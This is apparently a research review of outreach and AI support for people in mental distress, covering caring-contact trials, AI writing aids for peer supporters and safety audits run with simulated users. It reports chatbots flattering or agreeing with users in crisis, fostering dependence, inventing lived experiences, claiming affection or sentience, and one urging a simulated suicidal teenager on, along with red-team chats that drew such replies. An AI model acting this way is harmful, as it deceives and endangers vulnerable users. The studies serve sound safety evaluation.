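Receptivity is how able and willing someone is to take in a message and act on it at a given moment. Someone may want the message but be in a meeting, or be free at home but tired of the app. Data from phone sensors and calendars can help predict whether a person is free, but it is much less useful for predicting whether they want to hear from the program.

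Prompts can still come at inconvenient times when people choose the timing. In *Digital Prompts to Increase Engagement With the Headspace App*, a small study of a meditation app, parents could choose when prompts arrived, but most still said the timing was inconvenient. Eight of the ten dismissed at least one prompt, usually because they were too busy. When parents did act on a prompt, it was about three hours later, so there may be little point in timing a message to the minute.

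Prompts are likely to work less well as they repeat, because people stop noticing a signal that tells them nothing new. A reminder to write is also useless to someone who has already written that day. It competes with the roughly 50 other notifications a phone user gets daily, according to research cited by Bidargaddi and colleagues. Users who get annoyed enough can turn notifications off, and then they miss the useful ones too.

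Neither trial clearly showed this fading. In the Drink Less trial, the estimated effect shrank by 0.7% a day, or about a fifth over a month, but the confidence interval ranges from a halving to a 40% increase. Receiving a notification the day before also seemed to make the standard notification slightly less effective, but not the varied messages. This fits the idea that variety helps, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

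Even if a notification's relative effect stays constant, the number of extra visits can fall. For example, if a notification always makes people 3.5 times as likely to open the app, it adds 15 percentage points when 6% would have opened it anyway. It adds only 5 points once interest has dropped and 2% would have opened it anyway. Reminders may therefore bring back fewer people when more are leaving.

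### Letters that asked for nothing

In the 1970s, the Californian psychiatrist Jerome Motto worried that many suicidal patients lost touch with services after leaving hospital. He sent them short letters with lines such as "We hope things are going well for you", according to The Mental Elf's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*. He offered no therapy in the letters and didn't ask for a reply. University of Washington's *Caring letters show mixed results for veterans in crisis* reports that Motto had received letters as a soldier in the Second World War and remembered how much they helped, even from people he didn't know well.

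Researchers now call such messages caring contacts. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents* describes a randomised trial, published by Motto and Alan Bostrom in 2001, in which patients who had refused further treatment or hadn't followed through with it were sent letters for five years. Fewer of them died by suicide than of the patients who weren't sent letters. This is some of the best evidence for writing first, because these patients were at high risk and were not seeking help.

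Later trials used texts instead of letters, and their results were less clear. In one, Comtois and colleagues randomly assigned 658 US soldiers and marines at risk of suicide to standard care or standard care plus 11 texts over a year. The texts came from a clinician who had met each person at the start, according to MSRC's *Military Continuity Project (MCP)*.

Summaries of that trial seem to contradict each other. *Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)* reports no significant effect on suicidal thoughts, attempts or emergency visits. *One Size Does Not Fit All* reports that people who got the texts were less likely to have any suicidal thoughts over the year and made fewer attempts. The summaries differ mainly because the trial measured these things in more than one way. The texts made no significant difference to the primary outcomes, which were current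 suicidal thoughts and incidents such as hospital admission. The better results came from secondary measures, so they are weaker evidence.

Other trials and programmes have also had disappointing results. *Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)* cites a trial with US veterans in which caring emails did not reduce hospital visits or reported suicide attempts. Another analysis, covered by the medical news site MDedge, looked at letters sent to veterans and found no association between the letters and deaths or suicide-related events. But the veterans used more outpatient mental health care, so the letters may have reminded them that help was available.

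### Two reviews from March 2026

*Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 trials with 9,552 adults. In the 23 trials that measured further attempts, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with a brief intervention than in the comparison groups (95% interval 5% to 46%). When the researchers adjusted for studies that might be missing from the literature, the reduction fell to 16% and was no longer significant. They consider this adjustment unreliable when trials differ as much as these do.

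These figures provide little evidence about messages alone, because 17 of the 36 trials tested brief psychotherapy. Eleven tested remote contact, such as phone calls, letters and postcards, but Homan and colleagues give no pooled result for these. In their table, they mark seven of the 11 as not effective. That count is crude, because some trials were small and two compared phone calls with face-to-face follow-up instead of ordinary care.

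In one of the 11, a phone call one month after discharge had a significant effect, while a call at three months did not. This suggests that timing matters, but a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the earlier call worked better.

*Acute‐Phase Interventions After Self‐Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence* (Roncete, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 trials of interventions that began within a month of someone seeking care after self-harm. Brief contact didn't significantly reduce repeat self-harm at any follow-up. But in seven trials that followed people for more than a year, it was associated with 66% lower odds of suicide (95% interval 21% to 85%).

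It would be odd for contact to prevent deaths without reducing self-harm, although the self-harm results don't rule out a moderate benefit. Suicide is also rare, even among people who have recently self-harmed. Roncete and colleagues cite a rate of 439 per 100,000 people in the year after self-harm. At that rate, a typical trial of 185 participants would average less than one death a year, so a few deaths can determine the pooled result. The prediction interval for a new setting runs from a 93% reduction in the odds of suicide to a 62% increase.

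"Brief contact" in this review also often meant more than a message. Only seven of the 25 brief-contact trials were fully remote. The best-known of the 25, supported by the World Health Organization, began with a one-hour session, followed by nine further contacts.

The two reviews included different people, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether outreach prevents repeat attempts. Homan and colleagues required participants to have attempted suicide, while most trials reviewed by Roncete and colleagues accepted people who had harmed themselves, whether or not they had intended to die. Roncete and colleagues found signs of a larger benefit in trials that required suicidal intent. Neither review supports the claim that a supportive text alone prevents suicide attempts.

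### Screening students at 26 colleges

Outreach can also start before a crisis. In *Population-based RCT of a digital cognitive-behavioural guided self-help intervention* (Newman, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2026), students at 26 US colleges received an email inviting them to take an online mental health screen, and 39,194 did. Nearly half had, or were at high risk of, depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. The trial offered places to those who weren't already in treatment (*Training, supervision, and experience of coaches offering digital guided self-help*), and 6,205 took part.

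Half the students were offered a course of cognitive behavioural therapy on the SilverCloud platform, and the others were referred to care on their campus. The course's human coaches reviewed students' progress and sent them feedback by text. The course didn't use AI, according to WashU's *Study finds digital therapy app improves student mental health*.

Within six months, 74.4% of students offered a digital therapy course had started it, while 30.2% of those referred to campus mental health clinics had used services. The first share is about 2.5 times the second. UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *Digital therapy may outperform referrals to campus mental health clinics* (2026) describes uptake as seven times greater, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Students offered the course also counted as starting it if they opened the app once, while those with a referral had to attend a therapy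 session or get a new prescription to count as using services.

The health results are more convincing. The course group had 20% lower odds of having any of the disorders than the referral group at six weeks, 23% lower at six months and 18% lower at two years (95% interval 7% to 28%). If half of the referral group still had a disorder after two years, 18% lower odds would mean about 45% of the course group did. This modest difference for each student would add up to a large one across a university.

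This trial suggests that the offer that follows a first message matters a lot. Someone who learns that they may be depressed is more likely to start something already on their phone than to arrange an appointment. If an agent only recommends the counselling centre to students it identifies as struggling, most of them may never make an appointment. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of contacting people first, because both groups had received the same email and taken the same screen.

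### Language models that time or write the prompts

Developers have begun to use language models in just-in-time adaptive interventions, which prompt people based on current data. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), Haag and colleagues had GPT-4 decide when to prompt fictional patients recovering from heart problems and write the messages. Its prompts got better ratings than those by laypeople and health professionals, including for effectiveness. Because the patients were fictional, the effectiveness ratings were raters' predictions of how well the messages would work.

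Other designs use a language model for only part of the task. In *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025), a model infers a person's state from their own description. This could help with receptivity, because a statement like "I'm shattered and can't face anyone" contains information that a step count doesn't. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* combines a language model with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different options and gradually favours those that have worked in similar circumstances. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) compares bandits with language models in a field study.

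Designers who use a bandit algorithm have to define what counts as success. If success means a tap on the notification, the algorithm will learn to send whatever gets tapped, which might be messages that worry the user. An agent for vulnerable users would need a measure closer to their interests, such as their mood the next day, even though it is slower and harder to collect.

Micro-randomised trials would suit these agents. Whenever the model proposed an ordinary check-in, the program could send or withhold it at random, then ask about the user's mood the next day. ComPeer already sends or drops planned messages at random with a known probability, so its logs provide part of what such a trial needs. Researchers would have to exempt messages about acute danger, because withholding those at random would be unethical.

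### What an AI sender could copy

An AI agent could easily send messages as short as caring contacts. It could also demand nothing of the user, although this conflicts with how developers usually judge their products. In the JOOL and Drink Less trials, success was measured by whether people used the app. Motto's letters would have scored zero on that measure, because they came with no app to open and nothing to fill in. A company that adjusts its messages to get more replies will tend to move away from the kind Motto tested.

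Caring contacts are also infrequent. *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention*, a trial protocol for US veterans and service members, schedules 13 messages over a year, whereas ComPeer sent the average participant more than that in a week. A typical message in the protocol expresses hope that the person is doing okay and invites them to write back "if it helps". This makes replying optional, so someone who feels too low to answer has not failed to do what was asked.

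Outreach may also help more when it comes from an institution the person knows. People who get a letter after a hospital stay know why the sender has their address and where to go for help. Messages from a clinic's AI agent could have the same standing, but those from a start-up's app would not. None of the trials described here tested the sender's identity separately, so its importance is a plausible guess.

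Automated outreach can be open about being automated. The protocol for *SMS SOS*, an Australian trial for people treated in hospital after self-harm, specifies nine automated texts over a year. The texts use the patient's name, express concern and give numbers for crisis services. The first one tells patients that they can't reply.

A person who cares is harder to replace. In the veterans' protocol, the intervention "explicitly presumes a human-in-the-loop", and the timing of messages varies so that they don't seem mechanical. An AI agent that varied its timing for the same reason would be disguising what it is.

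How much this matters depends on why caring contacts work, when they do. Researchers still don't know, according to The Mental Elf. If the messages mainly remind people that help exists, software can do that. The extra outpatient visits among veterans fit this explanation. If the messages work because they show that someone has remembered the recipient, a program can send the same words, but they won't be true in the same way. Motto's wartime letters suggest that the person who remembers needn't be close to the recipient.

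A human sender can also act on a reply. In the military trial, staff referred people who answered in distress to mental health care and phoned them immediately if they seemed at risk of suicide, according to Florida Tech's *390 Military & Caring Texts*. A trial funded by the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention compares texts that people can answer with texts they can't. The researchers predicted that the one-way texts would do worse. The trial enrolled 854 people and was due to finish in March 2026, according to BiotechHunter's *Comparing Suicide Prevention Interventions to Guide Follow-up Care*. If the one-way texts do just as well, having someone available to reply may matter less than clinicians assume.

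Sending the messages takes little time, so a staff shortage is a weak reason to automate it. At 13 messages per person a year, someone who looked after 500 people would write about 26 each working day. An AI agent would save the most work by handling the replies, which are much harder to staff, especially at night. But mistakes in the replies could also do the most harm, and in the military trial people handled the replies.

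## AI inside human peer support: experiments and expert ratings

An AI can also help human supporters instead of replacing them. Someone in distress writes to a human peer, and the AI may suggest edits to the peer's reply or draft a whole one. It may also play a distressed client so that the supporter can practise. Some researchers have instead tried to pass on the experience of recovered patients through a chatbot, which again puts an AI in the peer's role.

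In human peer support, the AI offers unrequested help to the volunteer supporter rather than to the person in distress. The volunteer can ignore its suggestions and sees every message before the vulnerable user does. How much this protects the user depends on what the volunteer notices.

### Suggested edits: the HAILEY experiment

TalkLife is an online platform where people post about their problems and other users, mostly untrained, reply. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 experiment in which 300 TalkLife users each wrote replies to ten existing posts. After giving everyone brief training in empathy, the researchers randomly assigned them to write alone or with HAILEY, an AI writing aid. People in the HAILEY group could click a pop-up to get sentences to insert into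 their reply or swap for ones they had written. For a post about a stressful job, HAILEY might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!"

Other TalkLife users then compared the replies. They judged the reply written with HAILEY more empathic in 47% of comparisons, the unaided reply more empathic in 37%, and the two equal in the rest. On an automatic empathy score from 0 to 6, replies averaged 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without, an increase of about 20%, though both averages are low. The posts' original replies on TalkLife averaged 1.11, so the gap between them and the unaided volunteers' replies was larger than the gain from HAILEY. The training may explain part of that gap, but volunteers for such a study probably also care more about supporting others.

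HAILEY seemed to help people most when they said they found it hard to write replies. Their replies averaged 1.74 with it and 1.25 without it. But Sharma and colleagues asked about difficulty only after people had written their replies, so using HAILEY may have affected who reported it. About a fifth of the people offered HAILEY never used it, and their replies averaged 1.13. The researchers suggest that HAILEY could have helped them. But they scored well below the group that had no AI, so they were probably less skilled or less interested to begin with.

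One participant complained that the suggestions "would consistently assume I've been through the same thing". A supporter who accepted such a suggestion would be claiming an experience they had never had. Goel and colleagues found that language models invented experiences in replies to carers, but here the invented experience would appear under a real person's name.

The researchers removed posts about suicide and self-harm, the hardest cases, from the experiment. The people who had written the posts didn't rate the replies, so although HAILEY improved the writing somewhat, nobody knows whether it would have made the posters feel better.

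### Drafted replies: the Koko dispute

Koko is a service where users ask for support and reply to one another. Its assistant, Kokobot, offered supporters basic openings such as "I've been there", according to the journalist Ian Graber-Stiehl (2023). In October 2022, the company let some supporters use GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to draft a full reply, which they could edit, send or reject. The test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*.

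Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the test on Twitter in January 2023. He wrote that users rated the AI-drafted messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half, to well under a minute. He added that the approach "didn't work" once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people who were asking for help.

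Morris told Gizmodo that "people" meant himself and his team. He said Koko had explained the AI's role when users joined and had labeled each message "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". The company stopped the test after a few days because the messages felt "kind of sterile".

According to Morris, users knew about the AI, but knowing that a program helped write a message is different from consenting to an experiment. Consent normally requires an explanation of the possible harms and a chance to refuse. Koko didn't seek approval from an ethics board, and Gizmodo reports that it didn't need to. The psychiatrist John Torous argued that a company trying unproven technology on people in a vulnerable state should "overly disclose" what it is doing. Morris agreed that the industry should discuss whether such work needs outside review.

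The high ratings are weak evidence that the drafts were better. Morris reported them without explaining how the company compared the messages. The drafts also arrived faster, and someone who is upset may rate a reply higher just because it comes within a minute.

### Practising on simulated clients

Another drawback of live suggestions is that supporters may come to rely on them. An AI can instead help people practise before they talk to anyone in distress. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to a 75-minute practice session with simulated patients, with or without AI feedback on their replies.

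Trainees who got feedback improved by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said. Empathy fell by 0.52 standard deviations among those who practised without feedback. Louie and colleagues think this happened because the simulated patients objected to unwelcome suggestions but responded no differently to empathy, so trainees learned to drop both. Practice with a chatbot can therefore teach bad habits if the chatbot reacts wrongly. The researchers used language models to score the conversations. It is not yet known whether the gains last or carry over to real clients.

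### Where peer supporters and experts disagreed

People who supervise AI-drafted messages need to be able to recognise bad ones. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025) examines how far peer supporters and professionals agree on what good support is. Twelve trained peer supporters in Singapore each chatted for about half an hour with a distressed client played by GPT-4o. After each client message, the program offered three replies: an open question, an expression of empathy, and reassurance or guidance. Nine of the 12 used at least one suggestion, usually after changing it. Six professionals (four counsellors, a clinical psychologist and a medical social worker) then each reviewed recordings of two conversations.

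The experts' most common complaint was that supporters gave advice too early, before they understood the problem. The supporters saw themselves differently. One described trying to make the client feel "like they are in it together", but the expert who watched that conversation thought it resembled coaching. Experts also saw supporters assume feelings the client hadn't expressed, and in one case mistake polite agreement for progress. The experts judged 10 of the 12 conversations too demanding for someone in distress, because of long messages, abstract language or several questions at once.

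The most serious problem was missed signs of risk. The client told one supporter that it wanted to "escape from all these", which might have meant suicide or dropping out of a course. Experts were concerned that supporters responded to such statements with solutions before finding out what the client meant. An AI could help by flagging the phrase, and one supporter asked for links to resources when risk was high.

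Sim and colleagues warn against treating the experts' view as the correct one. Peer support has its own norms, and practical advice or a personal story may be a normal way to show care, especially where people tend to express distress indirectly. The experts also weren't fully consistent. One praised a supporter for writing "I totally get how you're feeling", but experts discouraged "I understand" as too general. Only one expert judged each conversation, so some of the disagreement may be due to personal taste.

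This defence works for advice and self-disclosure but is much less convincing for a possible mention of suicide, where asking what the person meant has little downside. Still, the client was a program that couldn't be in danger, and experts thought it calmed down too easily. The study therefore shows what professionals considered unsafe, but not what would have harmed a real person.

It also shows that human authorship is hard to recognise. One supporter's messages were so wordy and scripted that an expert wondered whether an AI had written them. The expert also thought the supporter had ignored better suggestions from the actual AI. Another supporter objected to the suggested phrase "I'm here for you, you are not alone" because it might encourage dependence if used too early. An agent that contacts users first could easily open with that phrase, and no supporter would be there to remove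 it.

### Learning from votes in a forum about suicide

Expert judgements are expensive, so in *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) looked for a cheaper way to teach a model what good support is. They collected more than 310,000 post-comment pairs from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people thinking about suicide get support from other users. They treated each comment's score, which is based on users' upvotes and downvotes, as a sign of quality.

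LLUMI has two parts, both based on a small open model that an organisation can run on its own computers. This helps protect privacy, because posts about suicide don't have to go to an outside company. One part drafts a reply from scratch. It first learned to imitate highly rated comments, then learned from pairs of replies in which one was preferred. In pairs of real comments, the preferred one had to score at least 15 points higher. A final round of training used ratings from people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid survey participants.

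Other Prolific participants rated LLUMI's drafts and real comments from the forum on a five-point scale. The drafts scored 4.06 for connection with the poster, compared with 1.94 for the real comments. For safety, the scores were 4.49 and 2.95. But GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model without the vote training, scored about the same as LLUMI. The researchers didn't ask people to rate LLUMI's underlying model without that training, so it's unclear how much the votes helped.

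There is a good case for using votes. Many people who vote on r/SuicideWatch have presumably been suicidal themselves and know how an empty reply feels. The forum has strong moderation, and votes reflect the views of far more people than any expert panel could include.

But most voters are bystanders, who might reward a moving plea to stay alive over a plain question such as "Are you safe tonight?", even if the question would help the poster more. Early comments also have more time to collect votes. A 15-point gap requires a busy thread, so posts that hardly anyone answered contribute little to this stage of training, although the people who wrote them may be the most isolated. Above all, votes don't measure what happened to the poster, so a comment that made someone feel worse can keep a high score for years. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that votes may reflect "what feels good to bystanders"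 and recommend combining them with human evaluation and expert review.

LLUMI's other part, which revises a reply that someone has already written, learned from rewrites by GPT-5-nano rather than directly from votes. GPT-5-nano was told not to suggest any hotline or crisis resource, so that replies would sound like a genuine Reddit user's. People on the forum may well have seen helpline numbers many times, but the rule is still odd for a forum about suicide, because a new poster could need one.

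Raters preferred LLUMI's revision to the original in 82% of comparisons, but their average rating for how well it kept the original writer's style was 2.67 out of 5, below the midpoint. The revisions were also more than three times as long as the originals, at 112 words against 33. LLUMI is meant to strengthen peer support without replacing it, but a volunteer who accepts such a revision sends a message mostly written by LLUMI.

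### A chatbot that says it has recovered

People who have recovered from an eating disorder can give hope to those who are still ill, but mentoring can be hard on the mentors. *Collective Voice* cites a pilot programme in which many mentors' symptoms increased during or after mentoring, even though they had been in recovery for over a year. This is a strong reason to look for a way to share their experience without asking them to relive it.

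The study compared two chatbots built on GPT-4. RecoveryTeller claimed to have recovered from an eating disorder and told a short story about itself before offering support. WellnessBot gave similar support as a mentor with no such history. Twenty-six women with eating disorders, some diagnosed and some self-identified, used both chatbots, in random order, for ten days each. Both chatbots sent daily nudges, so the comparison shows the effect of the persona, not the effect of unrequested contact.

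| Which chatbot rated higher? | RecoveryTeller | WellnessBot | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Bond | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Informational support | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Trust | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| Preferred overall | 9 | 13 | 4 |

Only the difference in bond is too large to attribute to chance in a group of this size. In interviews, several women said RecoveryTeller made them feel understood or hopeful, and one came to see her relapses as a normal part of recovery. Another felt further from recovery after hearing from someone who had already recovered. Some lost trust when they asked for details and got vague answers.

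The model behind RecoveryTeller made up its stories, despite what the paper's title suggests, because the researchers had no vetted collection of real ones. They told participants this at the start, but many still believed that the chatbot represented real people who had recovered. One thought its makers had built it with data from such people. Even a clear disclosure can therefore fail to change how people understand what they read.

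Invented experiences are riskiest when a user is in crisis. One participant wrote at dawn that she often felt like she wanted to die, and asked whether RecoveryTeller had ever felt that way. It replied that it had, "a lot", and that music had helped. This story was invented, as was ComPeer's about sleeping off an illness. Two researchers checked the conversations every day and reported no replies that encouraged self-harm.

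A more honest version could retell real people's accounts, with their permission and after clinicians had checked the accounts for details that might trigger symptoms. One participant asked for something similar, a chatbot that would tell her what other people do in situations like hers. The researchers also suggest using stories that clinicians have selected.

### What empathy ratings measure

The LLUMI ratings fit a wider pattern. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read about someone's experience and compared AI and human replies to it. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when the humans were trained crisis responders. The result held when the researchers revealed who had written each reply, so it doesn't depend on mistaking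 the AI for a person.

Late at night, a kind and attentive message from a program may help more than a careless one from a stranger. Humans get tired, and Sharma and colleagues saw empathy decline even during their half-hour study. They also cite psychotherapy research linking expressed empathy to better outcomes, so the wording of a reply probably matters.

But the raters in these experiments judged replies written to other people. They could tell whether a message sounded warm, but not whether the sender would remember the problem next week or notice that the person was getting worse. A long reply is also easier to read for a paid rater than for someone who can barely concentrate. LLUMI's drafts averaged 331 words, and in the Singapore study an expert criticised a supporter's message for having "too many words to take in".

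People also seem to want something that the ratings don't measure. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports this result from four studies. People may value another person making the effort, or they may be used to turning to humans, in which case the preference may fade as they get used to AI. Their choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

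### Why it may matter that someone has been there

A real peer's recovery is evidence that recovery is possible, which an invented one can't be. A peer can also answer follow-up questions from memory, whereas RecoveryTeller became vague. Peer support can help the person giving it too. Research cited in *Collective Voice* found that mentors in eating-disorder programmes often gain confidence and find meaning in helping others. Someone who gets support one year may give it the next. A chatbot can't offer users this chance to help because it doesn't need anything from them.

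However, having been ill doesn't make someone good at supporting others. One supporter in Singapore told a client "I am just like you too", and an expert thought the remark ignored how low the client was feeling. Recovered peers can also give wrong information or invite harmful comparisons. And some women felt comforted by RecoveryTeller even though its makers had told them its experience was simulated.

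The two sides are partly talking about different benefits. A well-written message may be enough to help someone feel understood for an evening, and the ratings are relevant evidence for that. But if the aim is to give someone grounds for hope or a place among other people, it matters whether the supporter's story is true and whether a person is replying. An AI that helps human supporters can meet both conditions, provided it never implies that they have had an experience they haven't mentioned.

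The same design could work for outreach, though none of the experiments described here tried it. A program might detect that a member of a support group has gone quiet and suggest that a volunteer get in touch. The volunteer would decide whether to write and what to say. The member would still hear from someone who had chosen to contact them, much as a friend who uses a calendar to remember birthdays still chooses to write. If the program also wrote the message and the volunteer only pressed "send", the member might reasonably feel misled about how much thought had gone into it.

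## Safety tests with simulated and role-played users in distress

In the Singapore study of peer supporters, a language model played a distressed client so that experts could see how the supporters responded. Safety researchers instead test how a chatbot responds when a script, a person or a model plays someone in distress. Because no real person is at risk, these tests can include suicidal or delusional users, whom many trials excluded. They show what a chatbot would write to such a person, but not how the person would feel afterwards.

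### Who plays the user, and who scores the replies

The simplest method is a fixed script. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) contains 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. 299 have one user message, and nearly all the rest have three. Every chatbot gets the same messages, so the comparison is fair, but the scripted user can't react to the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot asks "Are you safe right now?", the next message may ignore the question.

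In some tests, a person plays a user in distress and replies to the chatbot. The company Mpathic tested six major models with 300 clinician-designed role plays of 10 to 15 turns, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Role plays like these take a lot of skilled time, so researchers increasingly give the role to a second language model. They describe a character to it and let it chat with the chatbot. The research organisation Transluce used 157 simulated users to produce more than 50,000 conversations this way, according to *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026).

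Language models usually do the scoring too. In DistressBench, each conversation has its own clinician-approved checklist, and three models vote on whether the chatbot's last reply meets each item. The models agreed with the clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another. But when Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to judge whether each message in a conversation was safe, the clinicians agreed hardly more often than chance. Specific questions, such as whether the reply names a suitable crisis service, are much easier to score than the general question of whether a message is "safe".

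### An audit of nine chatbots

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, introduced SIM-VAIL, an auditing framework that first appeared in February 2026 and later in *Nature Medicine*. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays a user with one of five conditions: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which here means a strong fear of being abandoned. The user also has one of six intents. For a user with depression, these are:

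| Intent | What the user tries to get the chatbot to agree with |
|---|---|
| Belief validation | Nothing will improve, and I make things worse for others |
| Risky action | It makes sense to give up on work, relationships and looking after myself |
| Reassurance and avoidance | It's fine to cancel plans and skip therapy |
| Dependence | You're the only one who listens to me |
| Minimisation | Everyone feels like this, so I don't need help |
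| Glorification | My suffering makes me deeper than other people |

The team ran every combination of condition and intent three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each conversation from 1 to 10 for "concerning behaviour", and the average was a little over 4.

Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. Among the intents, glorification and dependence scored worst. The pairings that stood out were depression with glorification, mania with minimisation, and psychosis with dependence. The user in the last pairing trusts almost nobody except the chatbot and wants a special alliance with it. If an agent also messaged this user every morning, they could take the messages as further proof that it was their only loyal friend.

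The low scores for OCD may be misleading. Someone with OCD might ask whether their hands are clean, feel better when the chatbot says yes, and need to ask again an hour later. The harm comes from repeating this reassurance over weeks, so a single answer looks harmless. A ten-turn test conversation can't show this harm, but a daily check-in could cause it.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also ran the test with simulated users who had the same six intents but no mental health problem, and the chatbots scored lower for concerning behaviour. This supports the paper's central idea that a reply can be fine for most people but harmful to someone with a particular condition. For example, "That sounds exciting, go for it!" is a friendly reply to someone planning a holiday but a bad one if the person has hardly slept for four days and is about to spend their savings.

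The scores don't measure how often such harm happens in ordinary use, because the simulated users had instructions to seek bad answers. For example, the depressed user had to push the chatbot to agree that nothing will improve. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the real risk, since their 30 profiles can't cover every kind of vulnerability. But most real users don't spend ten messages trying to get a bad answer, so the true rate could also be lower.

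To check the simulation, 27 doctors rated 375 single exchanges. They found 80% of the simulated user's messages plausible or genuine. Their safety ratings correlated only moderately with the model's (0.49), but the doctors agreed with one another no better (0.41). None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. Microsoft paid for this part of the work. It employs one of the lead researchers, and its Copilot was not among the nine chatbots.

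### When user and chatbot make each other worse

The "loops" in the paper's title are exchanges in which the user and the chatbot reinforce each other. For example, a user suspects that the neighbours are watching them, and the chatbot replies that this must be frightening and that the signs do add up. The user feels understood and describes more signs, the chatbot accepts those too, and the user becomes certain. In a depression loop, the chatbot says it is understandable that the user has stopped seeing people, so the user withdraws further and comes back more hopeless.

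In the audit, the chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, especially with users who had mania or psychosis. This alone doesn't prove a feedback loop between user and chatbot, because the simulated user may have pushed harder each time. So the team went back to the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more and changed one message. When they made the user's preceding message calmer, the chatbot's reply became much safer. When they replaced the chatbot's reply with a better one and let the conversation continue, its next five replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average, with no clear sign that the benefit was fading.

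One bad reply therefore makes further bad replies more likely. But the effect is small, at 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and chatbots' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written could explain it without a loop. The team scored only the chatbot's replies, so the experiment can't show whether the simulated user became calmer.

Other simulations have different difficulties establishing cause and effect. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 16-turn conversations in which the user's distress rises either gradually or rapidly. Because the researchers set that course in advance, the design tests how a chatbot responds to someone who is getting worse, not whether the chatbot made them worse. *SimAI* (2026) bases its simulated users on a model of how psychological states affect one another, so their behaviour can change over a long exchange. However, any spiral it produces reflects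 real behaviour only if that model is accurate.

Real users get many of the same kinds of replies as simulated users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chats that users had submitted. In every user's chats, the chatbot had claimed romantic or strong platonic affection for them and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. The sample isn't representative, so it can't show how common such replies are.

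### Whether safeguards weaken in long chats

Several tests point to more problems in longer conversations, but only the SIM-VAIL audit scored every turn, and its conversations were short. In DistressBench, chatbots met 74.2% of the weighted checklist in conversations with one user message and 68.5% in those with several. Rein and colleagues don't attribute the difference to length, because the longer conversations may also have been harder or had stricter checklists. In Mpathic's role plays, chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

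DistressBench also has a separate set of 20 chats of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to get a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to misbehave. They succeeded in 18. The most common problem, in 15 chats, was that the model agreed with or flattered a user in crisis. In ten chats, it encouraged emotional dependence. The testers labelled whole chats, so the labels don't show whether the model's behavior got worse as a chat went on. The testers also chose topics where building rapport tended to work.

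Forty exchanges isn't much for an agent that writes every day. ComPeer's users averaged about 20 rounds of conversation in a week, so many would pass 40 exchanges within two weeks. The agent would also bring up old conversations from memory, a feature the SIM-VAIL audit didn't include.

As a conversation gets more serious, a chatbot can fail by withdrawing as well as by becoming too agreeable. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* summarises a study in which a chatbot withdrew in this way. Someone who had taken weeks to mention suicide might conclude from such a response that they shouldn't have.

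### Teenagers, and missing referrals

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) compared ten therapy and companion bots using fictional teenagers. Setting limits is a different skill from offering a helpline. For example, if a 15-year-old plans to stop taking their medication, giving them a phone number is not enough, because the bot needs to disagree with the plan.

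Brewster and colleagues also simulated teenagers in crisis, in a study reported by Science News (*As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*). General-purpose chatbots failed to point the teenagers to suitable resources in about 25% of conversations. Companion chatbots did worse on all five measures, including empathy and recognising when a professional should take over. One chatbot told a simulated suicidal teenager to go ahead. Peer-support agents have more in common with companion chatbots than with general-purpose ones, so they may share these weaknesses.

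A year later, Nix (2026) reported in TIME (*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*) that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to resources. Nix was probably describing DistressBench, which appeared the same month with the same main finding. Across its 25 models, chatbots missed at least one of the steps that clinicians wanted for getting the person help in 35.3% of the conversations where they had fully recognised a crisis.

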